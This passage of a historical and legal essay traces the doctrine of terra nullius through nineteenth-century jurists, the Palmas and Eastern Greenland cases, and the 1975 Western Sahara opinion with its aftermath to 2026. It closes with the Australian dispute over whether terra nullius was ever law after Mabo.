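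Engelhardt proposed a replacement expressing the wish that agreements with native chiefs should become the rule for occupations in "uncivilised" countries. Rivier had just described such agreements in the Congo, where, he said, a petty local tyrant sold doubtful rights of sovereignty for some cotton cloth or a few bottles of rum. The secretary-general, Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, opposed the replacement because he thought that barbarous peoples had no international good faith, that their treaties were worth little, and that even a violent occupation could be legitimate against a cruel people who kept slaves. He wanted Martitz's article deleted too.

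The members of the Institut struck out Martitz's definition. (The phrase that Fitzmaurice cites for its rejection belongs to a later vote, on an article of Engelhardt's about neutrality, but the result was the same.) Engelhardt and von Bar thought the definition unjust, Rolin-Jaequemyns thought it dangerous, and the Swiss jurist Gustave Moynier thought it unnecessary. Rivier said that the committee's job was to regulate claims between civilised states, and that deciding which lands they could occupy went beyond it. Because their objections differed, the vote does not show that most members thought Africans were sovereign.

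The *Projet de déclaration internationale relative aux occupations de territoires* (2017), which the Institut de Droit International adopted, does not define territorium nullius. It required an occupying state to set up a responsible local authority and announce its claim, and it extended both duties to protectorates, closing the gap left at Berlin. It also banned wars of extermination and protected native property, whether individual or collective. But the Institut could only recommend rules, and von Bar had warned that a state could follow all of them and still have no right to be in the territory.

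Martitz's way of thinking persisted after the vote. In *Chapters on the Principles of International Law* (1894), the Cambridge professor John Westlake asked whether the inhabitants could provide a government under which Europeans could live much as they did at home. If not, he thought a European state had to supply one. The Egba might have passed Engelhardt's test but failed Westlake's, because their councils had not been set up to serve European residents.

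### A hotel in no man's land

The phrase terra nullius owes much to Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago north of Norway with no native population. Whalers and hunters had used it for centuries, and around 1900 mining companies from several countries began staking claims to its coal. The islands had houses, a hotel and a bakery, but no government. In a 1909 article on how to organise them, the French diplomat Camille Piccioni called the islands terra nullius.

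The islands were terra nullius because no state was sovereign there, and he plainly did not use the term to deny the baker's right to his bakery. In practice, the lack of a sovereign meant that two companies claiming the same coal seam had no court to go to. Norway, Sweden and Russia met in 1910 to find a solution, and their draft convention would have kept Spitsbergen as terra nullius under a joint administration.

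The First World War ended that plan, and a treaty of 1920 gave Norway sovereignty instead. The treaty recognised existing rights and provided for a Danish commissioner to examine claims to land occupied before the signing. A mining company could therefore keep a claim it had made when the territory had no sovereign. Britain sent no such commissioner to New South Wales, although Bennelong could have given evidence about who owned Me-mel.

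### How little a state had to do

By the 1920s lawyers had to decide whether a territory was open to occupation and how much a state must do there to gain sovereignty.

The English lawyer Mark Frank Lindley took up the first in *The Acquisition and Government of Backward Territory in International Law* (1926). He surveyed writers from Vitoria onwards and found that, over three and a half centuries, most had held that land belonging to a politically organised people was not open to occupation, however "backward" the people. The view that only members of the family of nations had such rights was comparatively recent. If his count is right, Martitz's rule departed from the older law, although Martitz had presented it as the lesson of history.

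Lindley's test was fairly generous. A territory was not territorium nullius if its people habitually obeyed a common superior, or if their dealings with one another habitually followed recognised standards. The second condition covered peoples who had customs but no king. He nevertheless thought occupation had been the right method of acquiring Australia, because at the time there appeared to be no political society to deal with. By his own test this was a factual error, and the early reports of Hunter and Collins contained much of the evidence needed to correct it.

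Courts dealt mostly with the second question, in disputes between two states. In 1928 the Swiss jurist Max Huber decided whether the Netherlands or the United States owned the Island of Palmas, between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The island was about two miles long and had some 750 inhabitants. The United States had acquired the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and argued that Spain had discovered the island. Huber held that discovery gave at most an incomplete title, which a state had to complete by actually governing, and that Spain could not transfer more than it had.

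The Netherlands won on evidence of a "continuous and peaceful display" of sovereignty. The Dutch East India Company had made contracts with local rulers from 1677, and Dutch officials later taxed the islanders, handed out flags and sent help after a typhoon in 1904. Huber conceded that the record for the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had considerable gaps, but he did not expect frequent acts of government on a small and distant island "inhabited only by natives". He treated the contracts as part of the internal organisation of a colony rather than as agreements between equals. The local rulers, whose contracts supported the Dutch claim, had no standing of their own in the case.

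The Permanent Court of International Justice, set up alongside the League of Nations, required even less in 1933. Norway had announced in 1931 that it was occupying part of the coast of Eastern Greenland, which it considered terra nullius. Denmark replied that all of Greenland was already Danish. Denmark had almost no presence on the disputed coast, but it could point to laws, trading concessions, treaties that mentioned Greenland, and permits for expeditions.

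The court ruled for Denmark. It held that to establish sovereignty, a state needed the intention to act as sovereign and some actual display of authority. The judges observed that in thinly populated or unsettled country, tribunals had often accepted "very little in the way of the actual exercise of sovereign rights", provided the other state had no better claim.

That proviso explains much of the leniency, because the judges were comparing two weak claims. Neither claim came from the Inuit. The judges did mention Greenland's native people when discussing the medieval Norse settlements, which had died out by about 1500. Norway suggested that Norse sovereignty had ended with the settlements. The court answered that even if the native population had massacred the settlers, this would not count as conquest, because conquest required a war between two states.

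Denmark, as a recognised state, could therefore keep hundreds of miles of frozen coast by passing laws in Copenhagen, even though it had hardly even "ranged through" the country, in Vattel's terms. The people who had supposedly driven out its settlers gained no sovereignty by doing so.

### Jessup's letter

Greenland and Spitsbergen mattered to American lawyers because several governments were claiming parts of Antarctica, where permanent settlement was impractical. Scholars at Columbia University studied the history of exploration to find out what a state had needed to do to acquire terra nullius. Three of them, Arthur Keller, Oliver Lissitzyn and Frederick Mann, argued in 1938 that between 1400 and 1800 a formal ceremony, such as putting up a cross or reading a proclamation, had often been enough.

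In 1939 their colleague Philip Jessup, a professor of international law, wrote to ask Ernest Scott, a historian in Melbourne, whether Britain had treated Australia as terra nullius. Scott replied that it had, and set out his answer in "Taking Possession of Australia: The Doctrine of 'Terra Nullius' (No-Man's Land)", which the Royal Australian Historical Society published in 1940, after his death. He wrote mostly about the ceremonies by which Cook and later officers claimed the continent for Britain.

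Scott may have been the first historian to apply the term terra nullius to Australia. Cook, Bourke and the judges in *Cooper v Stuart* had not used it. When Scott's article appeared, international lawyers had commonly used the term for about thirty years, and Cook's claim to the east coast was 170 years old.

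## The Western Sahara advisory opinion of 1975 and its aftermath

Spain proclaimed a protectorate on the coast south of Morocco in December 1884, while the powers were meeting in Berlin. Ninety years later it was preparing to leave the territory, by then called Spanish or Western Sahara, and announced a referendum in which the inhabitants would choose their future. King Hassan II, who wanted the territory for Morocco, proposed in September 1974 that the two governments go to the International Court of Justice instead. The Court's *Western Sahara* (1975) quotes him as saying, "You, the Spanish Government, claim that the Sahara was res nullius." Morocco claimed the contrary, and Spain did not reply to the proposal.

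Morocco then turned to the UN General Assembly, which on 13 December 1974 asked the Court for an advisory opinion, a non-binding statement of the law. The first question was whether Western Sahara had been terra nullius when Spain colonised it. If it had not, the Court was to describe the territory's legal ties with Morocco and with the "Mauritanian entity", a new name for the tribes and emirates of the region where Mauritania later emerged. The Assembly also urged Spain to postpone the referendum.

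Four governments argued about the answer, and each had its own reasons to care:

- Spain objected that the UN had already settled on a referendum, so the state of affairs in 1884 no longer mattered. It was also mining a very large phosphate deposit in the territory.
- Morocco relied on a UN declaration of 1960, resolution 1514, which gave colonised peoples the right to determine their own future but also condemned breaking up existing countries. If Spain had cut the desert off from Morocco, decolonisation could mean giving it back, as Spain had done with the enclave of Ifni in 1969.
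- Mauritania made a similar claim to the southern part. It had reason to worry about its neighbour, since Morocco had claimed the whole of Mauritania until 1969.
- Algeria claimed no land and argued that the inhabitants should decide. It had fought a border war with Morocco in 1963 and had little wish to see it grow.

Morocco and Mauritania had both assented to a referendum in earlier years, while reserving their claims.

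### Paragraphs 79 to 83

The Court gave its opinion on 16 October 1975. Its reasoning on terra nullius takes up five paragraphs:

1. The judges applied the law in force at the time of colonisation, which they dated from 1884. In that law, terra nullius had a technical meaning, as the condition for a valid occupation (paragraph 79).
2. Whatever jurists had written, states of the period did not regard land as terra nullius if its tribes or peoples had "a social and political organization". States generally gained sovereignty over such land by agreement with local rulers, and the Court classed these agreements as derivative titles (paragraph 80).
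3. The tribes of Western Sahara were nomadic, but they had an organisation and chiefs who could represent them. Spain had dealt with them on that basis. In his order of 26 December 1884, the king took the Rio de Oro, the southern part of the territory, under his protection because "independent tribes" had signed documents with the agent of a Spanish colonial society (paragraph 81).
4. The territory was therefore not terra nullius. The judges did not need to decide whether the agreements were lawful, or whether the tribes had been subject to Morocco or part of a Mauritanian community (paragraphs 82 and 83).

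All sixteen judges agreed with this answer, although three had voted against giving one. Agreement was easy because, as the American judge Hardy Dillard pointed out in *Separate Opinion of Judge Dillard* (1975), no state before the Court, including Spain, maintained that the territory had been terra nullius. The French judge André Gros, in a declaration printed with the Court's opinion, called the question a sterile exercise, since no government had relied on the concept there in 1884 either.

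Spain's agreements with the tribes are good evidence that it regarded them as having authority over their land. Dillard quoted a remark from the hearings that "you do not protect a terra nullius". Two treaties of 1886 went further than protection. In one, tribes living between the Atlantic and the Adrar, a highland region in what is now Mauritania, ceded land to Spain. In the other, the emir of the Adrar recognised Spanish sovereignty over his country.

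The agreements are much weaker evidence that Spain acquired the territory fairly. Vice-President Fouad Ammoun, a Lebanese judge, noted that the Spaniards who signed the 1886 treaties were private persons whom their government had not authorised beforehand. The Court did not address that problem. Its finding that the territory was not terra nullius could even have helped Spain, because if the tribes had authority over the land, they could in principle have transferred it.

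### Wells, pasture and burial grounds

In paragraphs 87 and 88 the judges described how people held land in a desert with little and irregular rain. Most were nomads who moved with their animals along fairly regular routes that depended on the season and where they could find water. The tribes shared the right of pasture, but land fit for crops was more often subject to separate rights. A permanent water-hole belonged to the tribe that had brought it into use, but anyone could draw from it if they followed customs about who went first and how much they took. Many tribes had recognised burial grounds, where they and their allies gathered.

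Such a well had an owner with a duty to share it. A traveller who drank there under that rule might easily have concluded that the well had no owner. The well would also have passed Locke's test, since somebody had worked to open it. Locke's test would not cover the pasture, but Wolff's argument about wandering families does.

Authority within a tribe usually lay with a sheikh, who needed the assent of the Juma'a, an assembly of leading members. Each tribe applied its customary law along with Koranic law. Mauritania told the Court that every tribe had a well-defined migration area, and that colonial frontiers had cut through these areas. Some wells and burial grounds in the Rio de Oro belonged to Mauritanian tribes, while tribes from Western Sahara owned palm oases on the other side. France and Spain had recognised the difficulty in 1934, when they agreed to let the nomads keep crossing the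 frontier.

Gros thought this description was idyllic and that the desert had been a harsh place where tribes asserted their independence by force of arms. The judges had only briefly mentioned that tribes often fought each other. This fighting does not show that the wells were unowned, since it may often have started because a tribe owned a well.

The people's rights to wells, pastures and graves played no direct part in the Court's answer on terra nullius. The Court used them later, when it discussed ties with Mauritania. In paragraphs 80 and 81 the judges asked whether the people had an organisation and chiefs, because the dispute was about sovereignty. A people with such rights but no chief whom a foreigner could recognise might still have failed that test.

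### How much organisation is enough

The Court held that land did not count as terra nullius in the late nineteenth century if its inhabitants had a social and political organisation, but it did not specify how much organisation they needed. This is narrower than holding that inhabited land can never be terra nullius, although lawyers and campaigners often cite the opinion as the end of terra nullius. Justice John Toohey of the High Court of Australia later cited it in *Mabo*.

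The Saharan tribes clearly had the social and political organization the court required, so the judges had no reason to define it. A harder case would be a people who lived in small bands, settled disputes by custom and had no one entitled to sign agreements for all of them. Lindley's test of 1926 was clearer because it expressly covered peoples who had customs but no common ruler.

The Court also based its rule on what states had done. If most governments in 1884 had treated organised African peoples as though they had no sovereignty, the same method would have led the judges to the opposite answer, however unjust the practice. Old titles are judged by the law of their time because otherwise every change in the law could reopen every frontier. But the inhabitants had no part in making that law, which came from the practice of the states that were taking their land.

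### Ammoun and the argument from Zaire

Ammoun wanted a broader ruling. In *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Ammoun* (1975), he took up an argument that Bayona-ba-Meya, the senior president of Zaire's supreme court, had made at the hearings. Bayona-ba-Meya held that a person is born from the land, remains attached to it and must one day return to it to join his ancestors. He saw this tie as the basis of ownership, or rather of sovereignty, so land with a people born from it is never open to a stranger. Ammoun concluded that Bayona-ba-Meya would not count any inhabited territory as terra nullius.

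The argument has an advantage over the Court's because it does not require measuring how organised a people is. It also suits the Sahara, where tribes gathered at their burial grounds. But it works better against a coloniser from overseas than between neighbours. Tribes from both sides of the later frontier had graves and wells in the same desert, so a rule about ancestral ties does not readily show which of them should govern it.

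Ammoun also praised the Algerian representative, Mohammed Bedjaoui, for dividing the history of terra nullius into three periods. In Roman times the term covered whatever was not Roman, in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries whatever had no Christian ruler, and in the nineteenth whatever did not belong to a "civilised" state. In each period the claimants did define the term so that outsiders' land qualified, but the scheme oversimplifies the history. Vitoria had rejected the Christian version in 1539, and the Institut de Droit International struck out a version of the "civilised" one in 1888.

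Ammoun got some of his history wrong. He placed Vattel in the nineteenth century, although Vattel died in 1767. He also credited Vattel with the view that only uninhabited land was terra nullius, but Vattel's passages on North America contradict that view.

Ammoun condemned terra nullius but did not side with the tribes. He argued that the territory was not terra nullius because of its ties with Morocco and Mauritania, rather than because the tribes were independent. He considered the ties with Morocco to be ties of sovereignty, so his view favoured Morocco's claim to the territory.

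### Whether states behaved as the Court described

In paragraph 80, the Court said that states had not, in practice, regarded organised peoples' land as terra nullius. Ammoun called the paragraph a considerable step forward, but his account of the past contradicts it. He wrote that the governments at the Berlin conference had regarded sub-Saharan Africa as "an immense terra nullius".

The Court cited no treaties or historians for its general claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Its statement that governments acquired African territory mainly through agreements agrees well with van der Linden's cases and the text of the Berlin articles. On this point, the Court's account fits the historical record better than Ammoun's.

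The claim that governments regarded these agreements as derivative titles is weaker. A government might collect chiefs' signatures because it believed the chiefs were sovereign, or because it wanted a document to show its rivals. Neither Martitz's theory of such agreements nor Huber's treatment of the Dutch contracts in the Island of Palmas case fits easily with the idea that the chief was passing on a title of his own.

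The Court was probably right about what governments did, but it probably oversimplified their reasons. Its finding also covers only "the relevant period", which began in 1884, so it is not evidence of how Britain regarded Australia in 1788.

### Allegiance without sovereignty

Judge Dillard called the Assembly's two questions "loaded". On a literal reading, they implied that if the territory had not been terra nullius, it must have had legal ties with Morocco or Mauritania. The judges avoided this implication by treating the tribes' own organisation as enough to show that the territory had not been terra nullius. Morocco and Mauritania then had to prove their ties separately.

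Morocco claimed to have possessed Western Sahara since time immemorial. It compared its case with Denmark's claim to Eastern Greenland, where an earlier court had accepted very little evidence of government. The judges found the comparison weak because organised tribes were constantly crossing Western Sahara and often fighting there. The tribes' organisation therefore counted against Morocco as well as against the view that the territory was terra nullius, because people were already in charge there and a distant ruler needed better evidence that he governed them.

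The evidence that the sultan had governed Western Sahara was weak. Morocco at the time included areas that he governed and areas, called the Bled Siba, where tribes did not submit to him in practice. Morocco regarded the Bled Siba as a form of decentralised government. But the land just north of Western Sahara was already part of the Bled Siba, and it is hard to show that a sultan governed people who lived beyond tribes that did not obey him.

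The judges drew different conclusions from a treaty of 1861, under which the sultan was to use his authority to protect Spanish sailors wrecked at Wad Noun, a district north of the territory, or elsewhere on his coast. Ammoun reasoned that Spain would not have asked him to use authority he did not have. But the Spanish judge Federico de Castro wrote in *Separate Opinion of Judge de Castro* that people on that coast held shipwrecked sailors for ransom, and that the sultan sometimes had to pay it. A ruler who buys captives back from his supposed subjects may have some influence over them, but he does not have much control. De Castro also found that none of the 50 old maps Spain had supplied put Morocco's frontier south of the Dra'a river, which lies north of Western Sahara.

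De Castro also asked whether Morocco had acquired the desert by conquest, treaty or occupation, and if by occupation, whether the Sahara had then been terra nullius. Morocco had gone to the Court to deny that the land was terra nullius when Spain arrived, but to claim it by occupation, Morocco would have had to show that it was terra nullius when Morocco itself arrived.

The International Court of Justice found, by 14 votes to 2, that some of the tribes had owed allegiance to the sultan. According to the summary of its opinion, *Western Sahara*, this tie ran through Tekna caids, local leaders in the Noun region, and covered "some, but only some" of the nomads. The Court also found, by 15 votes to 1, that there were legal ties between the territory and the Mauritanian entity. These were the tribes' rights to the pastures, wells and other land they used on both sides of the later frontier.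 Neither set of ties amounted to territorial sovereignty.

Gros objected that these ties were ethnic, religious or cultural rather than legal, and that the Court could not name the tribes concerned or say how long the ties had lasted. Dillard considered a stricter test, under which a tie is legal only if people feel that they must obey a ruler, not just that they should out of religious feeling or courtesy. He doubted that the evidence for Morocco met it. But he was reluctant to apply a European distinction between religious and secular power to people who did not make it, so he did not vote against the finding.

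The lack of sovereignty mattered most for the territory's future. Spain had not cut the desert out of an existing state, so the judges found nothing in the old ties that could displace the inhabitants' right to self-determination. Dillard wrote that it is "for the people to determine the destiny of the territory". Under a companion resolution to the declaration of 1960, the inhabitants could become independent, associate freely with another state or join one. In *Declaration of Judge Nagendra Singh*, the Indian judge added that the ties could suggest which options to offer them but could not justify a transfer without consulting them.

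The Court had ruled out terra nullius, Moroccan sovereignty and Mauritanian sovereignty. *The Question of Sovereignty in the Western Sahara Conflict* reasonably infers from the opinion that the land belonged to the Western Saharans, but the judges did not draw that conclusion. They described many tribes, several of them independent of one another, whose routes also ran through Morocco, Mauritania and Algeria. The Court did not decide whether a distinct Sahrawi people already existed in 1884, as Spain had argued.

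### The Green March and the missing referendum

On the day of the opinion, Hassan II told Moroccans that the Court had confirmed their claim, and called for 350,000 unarmed volunteers to march into the territory. He argued that allegiance to the sultan was the same as sovereignty. Ammoun had reasoned in much the same way, but the majority had specifically refused to equate the two.

Moroccan troops entered the territory at the end of October, and the volunteers crossed the border on 6 November in the Green March. The UN Security Council deplored the march and told Morocco to withdraw. Hassan called the volunteers back after three days, by which time Spain was ready to negotiate. Spain agreed in the Madrid Accords of 14 November to hand the administration to Morocco and Mauritania, and it had left by the end of February 1976.

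The three governments promised to respect the views of the population, expressed through an assembly Spain had set up. Most of its members declared it dissolved in protest, and a remnant later endorsed the handover. In 2002 the UN's chief lawyer, Hans Corell, advised that the accords had not transferred sovereignty and that Spain could not have transferred it on its own.

The Polisario Front, a Sahrawi independence movement, went to war with both new occupiers, and tens of thousands of Sahrawis fled to camps in Algeria. Mauritania gave up its claim in 1979 and Morocco took over its share, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). A ceasefire followed in 1991, along with a UN mission, MINURSO, to monitor it and organise a referendum.

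The referendum never took place, largely because the two sides could not agree on who could vote. UN officials spent years interviewing applicants and asking tribal elders to identify them. By early 2000 they had accepted about 86,000 people and faced more than 130,000 appeals. Each side had an interest in who qualified, but eligibility was also hard to determine. The Court had described tribes whose routes crossed every frontier in the region, and the UN had to decide which of their descendants belonged to the territory.

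### Consent to trade

The question of who could represent the territory arose again over the European Union's 2019 agreements with Morocco, which covered goods including fish and tomatoes and extended to Western Sahara. The European Commission had first consulted people and organisations there. Polisario challenged the agreements, and on 4 October 2024 the EU's Court of Justice upheld rulings that annulled the EU's approval of them.

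The European judges held that the agreements needed the consent of the people of Western Sahara, not of the territory's current inhabitants. Most of those inhabitants were not members of that people, many of whom lived in exile, so the Commission had largely consulted the wrong group.

The judges accepted that consent could be presumed. An agreement could be valid if it imposed no obligations on the people of Western Sahara and gave them a specific, substantial and verifiable share of the benefits from the territory's resources. This may protect them from the worst bargains, but a share of the proceeds does not give them the chance to refuse. In October 2025 the EU and Morocco began provisionally applying a revised trade arrangement that again covers goods from the territory.

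### From resolution 2797 to December 2026

On 31 October 2025 the Security Council moved closer to Morocco's position. In resolution 2797 it used Morocco's 2007 plan as the basis for negotiations. Under that plan, the territory would have its own local government while Morocco kept sovereignty. The Council said genuine autonomy of this kind could be the most feasible outcome. It also called for a mutually acceptable solution that provided for self-determination.

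The 1975 opinion does not rule out Moroccan sovereignty. Dillard wrote that any free choice by the people satisfies self-determination, and joining Morocco was one of the options. But the Council favoured an outcome before anyone had asked the people.

Direct talks on the plan went through three rounds in early 2026, according to allAfrica's *La réitération solennelle de Guterres* (2026). The UN mission then lost its mandate. On 30 October 2026, Xinhua reported, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the mandate with significant changes, and a Russian draft for a simple one-year renewal won only three votes. Two days later, the UN secretary-general announced that the mission would end after 35 years (Reuters, *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years*, 2026). Morocco's Royal Office welcomed the failed votes as a step towards closing the issue at the UN,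 according to allAfrica's *Morocco Welcomes Failure to Renew UN Mission in Western Sahara* (2026).

Neither side has changed its main demand. Polisario's foreign minister, Mohamed Yeslem Beissat, offered to negotiate if Morocco respected the Sahrawis' right to choose freely, but considered the autonomy plan a failure (No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, *El Frente POLISARIO, dispuesto a negociar con Marruecos*, 2026). A senior Moroccan official, himself Sahrawi, told a Moroccan news site that autonomy would go ahead with or without Polisario (Faouzi, *Ould Errachid*, 2026).

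At the start of December 2026, Morocco controlled most of Western Sahara and was seeking an agreement with Sahrawi representatives. It was also lobbying the UN to remove the territory from its list of non-self-governing territories, according to Africa Intelligence's *How Rabat intends to capitalise on UN mission's withdrawal from Western Sahara* (2026). In 1975 the Court had treated the inhabitants' right to self-determination as one shared by the people of every non-self-governing territory.

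## The dispute over whether terra nullius was ever the law, 1993 to today

In a 1993 address about *Mabo*, Prime Minister Paul Keating called terra nullius a lie, "the convenient fiction that Australia had been a land of no one", a passage the historian Michael Connor quotes in *Australia's shaky foundation for native title rights*. Many Australians likewise came to understand the phrase as the law under which Britain had taken their country. Over the next decade several historians and lawyers denied that it had ever been the law.

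In much of the dispute, people were talking about different things. Someone who said that terra nullius had been the law could mean that colonists used the words, that a court had relied on the rule to reject a land claim, or that officials treated the land as if nobody owned it. The evidence is different for each of these claims.

### The positions

Henry Reynolds, a historian of frontier conflict, made the phrase "terra nullius" widely known with *The Law of the Land* (1987). He called it "the single most important feature of the British expropriation of Aboriginal land" and argued that it had become accepted legal doctrine within a generation of settlement. Some of the *Mabo* judges wrote in similar terms. In a passage that Nettheim reproduces, Justices William Deane and Mary Gaudron held that the lands of the continent "were not terra nullius" in 1788. They thought the legal basis for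 dispossession had been the belief that the lands were terra nullius, together with the belief that the Crown owned everything.

David Ritter, a lawyer, replied in 1996 that the judges had no such doctrine to overturn. Van Krieken (2000), in *From Milirrpum to Mabo*, quotes his main point that no court in an early Australian or English case said that Aboriginal people lacked rights to their land because the country was terra nullius or "desert and uncultivated". Ritter thought the colonists needed no doctrine because they considered it self-evident that Aboriginal people had no such rights.

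Connor made a broader attack in a 2003 magazine essay and then in a book, *The Invention of Terra Nullius*. In the book's introduction, which appears in Quadrant's *History Wars* (2005), he defined the phrase as territory without sovereignty and denied that it had anything to do with Australia's eighteenth-century history. He did not deny that Britain took Aboriginal land, and wrote in *Error Nullius Revisited* that "loss, dispossession, theft, are far clearer in plain English".

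The historian Bain Attwood criticised Reynolds's account on different grounds. In *The Law of the Land or the Law of the Land* (2004), he called it "in some senses true" but wrote that by the standards of academic history "it can be regarded as a lie". Commentators seized on the word "lie", and in 2006 David Flint, an emeritus professor of law, asked in a national newspaper whether it was time to sue over *Mabo*. Attwood's more lasting objection was to the search for a founding doctrine, which he thought misrepresented decades of dispossession as a legal event and gave the law a causal role it had not had.

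Other scholars kept part of the older account. Merete Borch used terra nullius as shorthand for treating inhabited land as legally unowned, but argued in 2001 that Britain had no settled rule of this kind in 1788. Fitzmaurice replied to the critics in 2007 that although the phrase came late, it grew out of the same European tradition of argument about occupation as the older reasoning. Benton and Straumann questioned that tradition's Roman origins. Roman law had a rule for unowned things but no doctrine of terra nullius, and they found that empires often borrowed Roman ideas about possession instead, mainly to keep out other Europeans.

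### Whether anyone used the words

Connor was right that the colonists did not use the phrase. Ford and Clemens (2019) report in *Barron Field's Terra Nullius Operation* that it appears nowhere in the records of colonial administration, from Cook's instructions of 1768 to the 1900 Act that created the Australian federation. They found a few early uses elsewhere, including an 1866 discussion of whether the North American West was terra nullius and still open to discovery.

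Reynolds (2007), in *The Judges Judged*, replied that nobody had ever claimed the term *terra nullius* was in use in 1788. He pointed out that nobody objects when economic historians write about gross domestic product in early New South Wales, although the colonists did not know that term either.

The comparison is fair, but some people did think the phrase was old. Connor found historians on an academic mailing list in 2002 who guessed that it came from Vattel or Dutch explorers. Two of the *Mabo* judges, Brennan and John Toohey, had repeated Judge Ammoun's mistaken statement that Vattel defined terra nullius.

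Connor also held that the judges got the idea from historians, and from Reynolds in particular. His own chronology makes this doubtful. Daniel O'Connell had written in a 1965 law textbook that Britain treated Australia as terra nullius. In 1977 Paul Coe, an Aboriginal lawyer, took the term from the Western Sahara opinion and used it in a claim before the High Court. One judge discussed it in a dissent two years later, well before Reynolds's book. Reynolds added that Brennan cited Lindley's book of 1926 when he first used the phrase, and that Toohey cited the Western Sahara opinion. (Reynolds thought that no historian had used it before 1981, and so missed Scott's article of 1940.)

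Connor's criticism of how Reynolds quoted the lawyer T.J. Lawrence is harder to answer. Lawrence's textbook, first published in 1895, described territory outside the "family of nations" as res nullius. According to Connor, Reynolds replaced "res nullius" with "terra nullius" in square brackets. Lawrence was writing about territory, so the change hardly affects his meaning, but it hides his wording from readers who want to know when lawyers started using "terra nullius".

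### Whether a court applied the rule

Deane and Gaudron found four earlier Australian cases that supported the Crown's ownership of everything. They concerned a coal seam (1847), a public park (1889), Government House in Sydney (1913) and a racecourse (1959). No Aboriginal person was a party to any of them, and the judges could decide them without addressing Aboriginal title.

Deane and Gaudron conceded that these statements were "little more than bare assertion". They argued that the judges had been brief because they thought the point was obvious. Ritter started from much the same lack of discussion and concluded that there had been no legal doctrine at all. All three accept that judges assumed Aboriginal people owned nothing, but they disagree about whether an untested assumption counts as a legal rule.

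Before *Mabo*, only one Australian court had ruled directly on whether the common law recognised native title, the Australian term for Indigenous people's rights in land under their own traditional laws and customs. In *Milirrpum v Nabalco* (1971), Justice Richard Blackburn rejected a claim by Yolngu people whose country in the Northern Territory was being mined for bauxite. He did not use the phrase terra nullius, and he found that the Yolngu had an elaborate system of law. Van Krieken argues that the supposed emptiness of the country made no difference to the result. Blackburn held that the common law did not recognise communal native title in any colony, settled or conquered, unless a statute or the government had provided for it.

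This is a strong argument, but elsewhere in his reasoning Blackburn did rely on the assumption that the land had no owner. He considered himself bound by earlier rulings that the Crown had owned all of New South Wales from the start. The Yolngu's barrister, Edward Woodward, objected that those rulings depended on a factual belief that the land was unoccupied, and so could not bind a court that had evidence of occupation. Blackburn answered that the classification of the colony was a matter of law. Ritter's statement about early cases is correct, but by 1971 a judge had used the old assumption as one of several grounds for rejecting an Aboriginal claim.

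No court decided the question until 1971, partly because governments had kept it away from judges. James Crawford, an international lawyer, called the earlier lack of decisions "calculated ignorance". Woodward advised the Yolngu not to appeal because he feared that the High Court might cast doubt on Blackburn's favourable findings about their law.

Van Krieken thinks that the *Mabo* judges weakened their own case by presenting the decision as the overthrow of a doctrine. Toohey had a simpler argument available, that existing interests in land survive annexation unless it is shown to have destroyed them. Privy Council decisions in African cases, including *Amodu Tijani*, supported this argument. Instead, Harry Gibbs, a retired chief justice, could complain that the Court had reportedly overturned something "unknown to the common law". The public version is still simpler than the cases. NFSA's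 *Territory practically unoccupied*, a page for students, states that Australian courts "had defended the doctrine of terra nullius" before *Mabo*, although Coe was the first litigant to attack it by that name.

### Whether officials acted as if the land had no owners

The best-supported point is that colonial governments granted and sold Aboriginal land for decades without buying it, as Banner's account of colonial policy shows. Scholars still dispute whether officials did this because they held a theory about unowned land or adopted that theory only after taking the land.

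Ford and Clemens support the second view. They trace the first official statement to Barron Field, a judge in Sydney, in the tax dispute of 1819, when the colony was already thirty years old. Field's case against the governor's taxes works only if Britain had not conquered New South Wales, but he did not say so, and the law officers in London had to add that premise. They also find that officials and judges used the idea mainly to settle disputes among colonists, and only rarely when Aboriginal people's rights were at issue.

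This fits the argument of Attwood's 2020 book, *Empire and the Making of Native Title*. According to the historian Gareth Knapman's review, *Bain Attwood on the not so terra nullius* (Honest History, 2021), Attwood holds that officials treated legal concepts as "a resource rather than a script", and that they did not negotiate for land in New South Wales because they were relatively well armed and met no powerful rival. Borch gives them a somewhat better motive, suggesting in a passage that Connor quotes that the government thought "there would be room for everybody" and left itself free to change the policy once it knew more.

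Reynolds finds it highly improbable that the planners ignored the law. Britain had governed colonies for more than a century, and before the First Fleet sailed the planners had to decide whose law would apply at Botany Bay. They chose English law. But choosing the law that would govern the convicts did not settle who owned the land around them, and Reynolds moves rather quickly from the first question to the second. The majority in *Mabo* kept English law as the law of the colony and still found that native title had survived.

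Knapman objects to Attwood on different grounds, pointing out that British officials described Penang, in what is now Malaysia, as "uncultivated and uninhabited" as early as 1784, although people lived there. Officials were therefore already describing inhabited land this way before the First Fleet sailed, and Field did not have to invent the formula. The philosopher Immanuel Kant also knew the argument. Ford and Clemens recount that in 1797 he named the people of New Holland (now Australia) when he condemned founding colonies by force on thinly populated land.

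Knapman also worries that if the old language of justice was hollow, people have little reason to trust modern treaties with Aboriginal nations. This worry is reasonable, but it does not show that Attwood is wrong about 1788.

Officials probably differed over whether Aboriginal people owned the land. Governor King granted land that he thought belonged to them, while other officials seem to have believed the land they granted was unowned. The grants look the same in both cases, so historians cannot settle the argument between Reynolds and Attwood from the grants alone.

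### What Mabo left in place

Another criticism is that terra nullius did affect Australian law, and that the judges rejected only one of its two uses. Brennan rejected it as a reason for denying Aboriginal ownership. But to explain how Britain became sovereign, he relied on the enlarged terra nullius of international law, which included land whose inhabitants had no permanent political society. Lavery (2019), in *No Decorous Veil*, concludes that Australian sovereignty still rests on classing Aboriginal people as "backward", a term from the title of Lindley's book.

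Aboriginal scholars have taken the criticism further. Irene Watson, a Tanganekald and Meintangk legal scholar, argues that terra nullius continues for as long as the state decides which parts of Aboriginal law count. In her view, Aboriginal law never depended on the state's recognition, and native title is a poor substitute for that law. Aileen Moreton-Robinson, a Goenpul scholar, describes a "possessive logic" by which a white state keeps reaffirming its ownership of the country. She sees the High Court's native title decisions as part of this logic because the Court sets the terms on which Aboriginal people can own land.

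The Court has replied that it cannot hear the question, because, as Brennan held in *Mabo*, nobody can challenge the Crown's acquisition of sovereignty in an Australian court. Australian courts get their authority from the state whose sovereignty is in dispute, so a ruling against the state would also undermine their power to make it. Chief Justice Anthony Mason rejected a claim of Wiradjuri sovereignty in 1993 and, the following year, an argument that Aboriginal people were exempt from the ordinary criminal law. An international court could in principle consider the matter, but only states can sue in the International Court of Justice.

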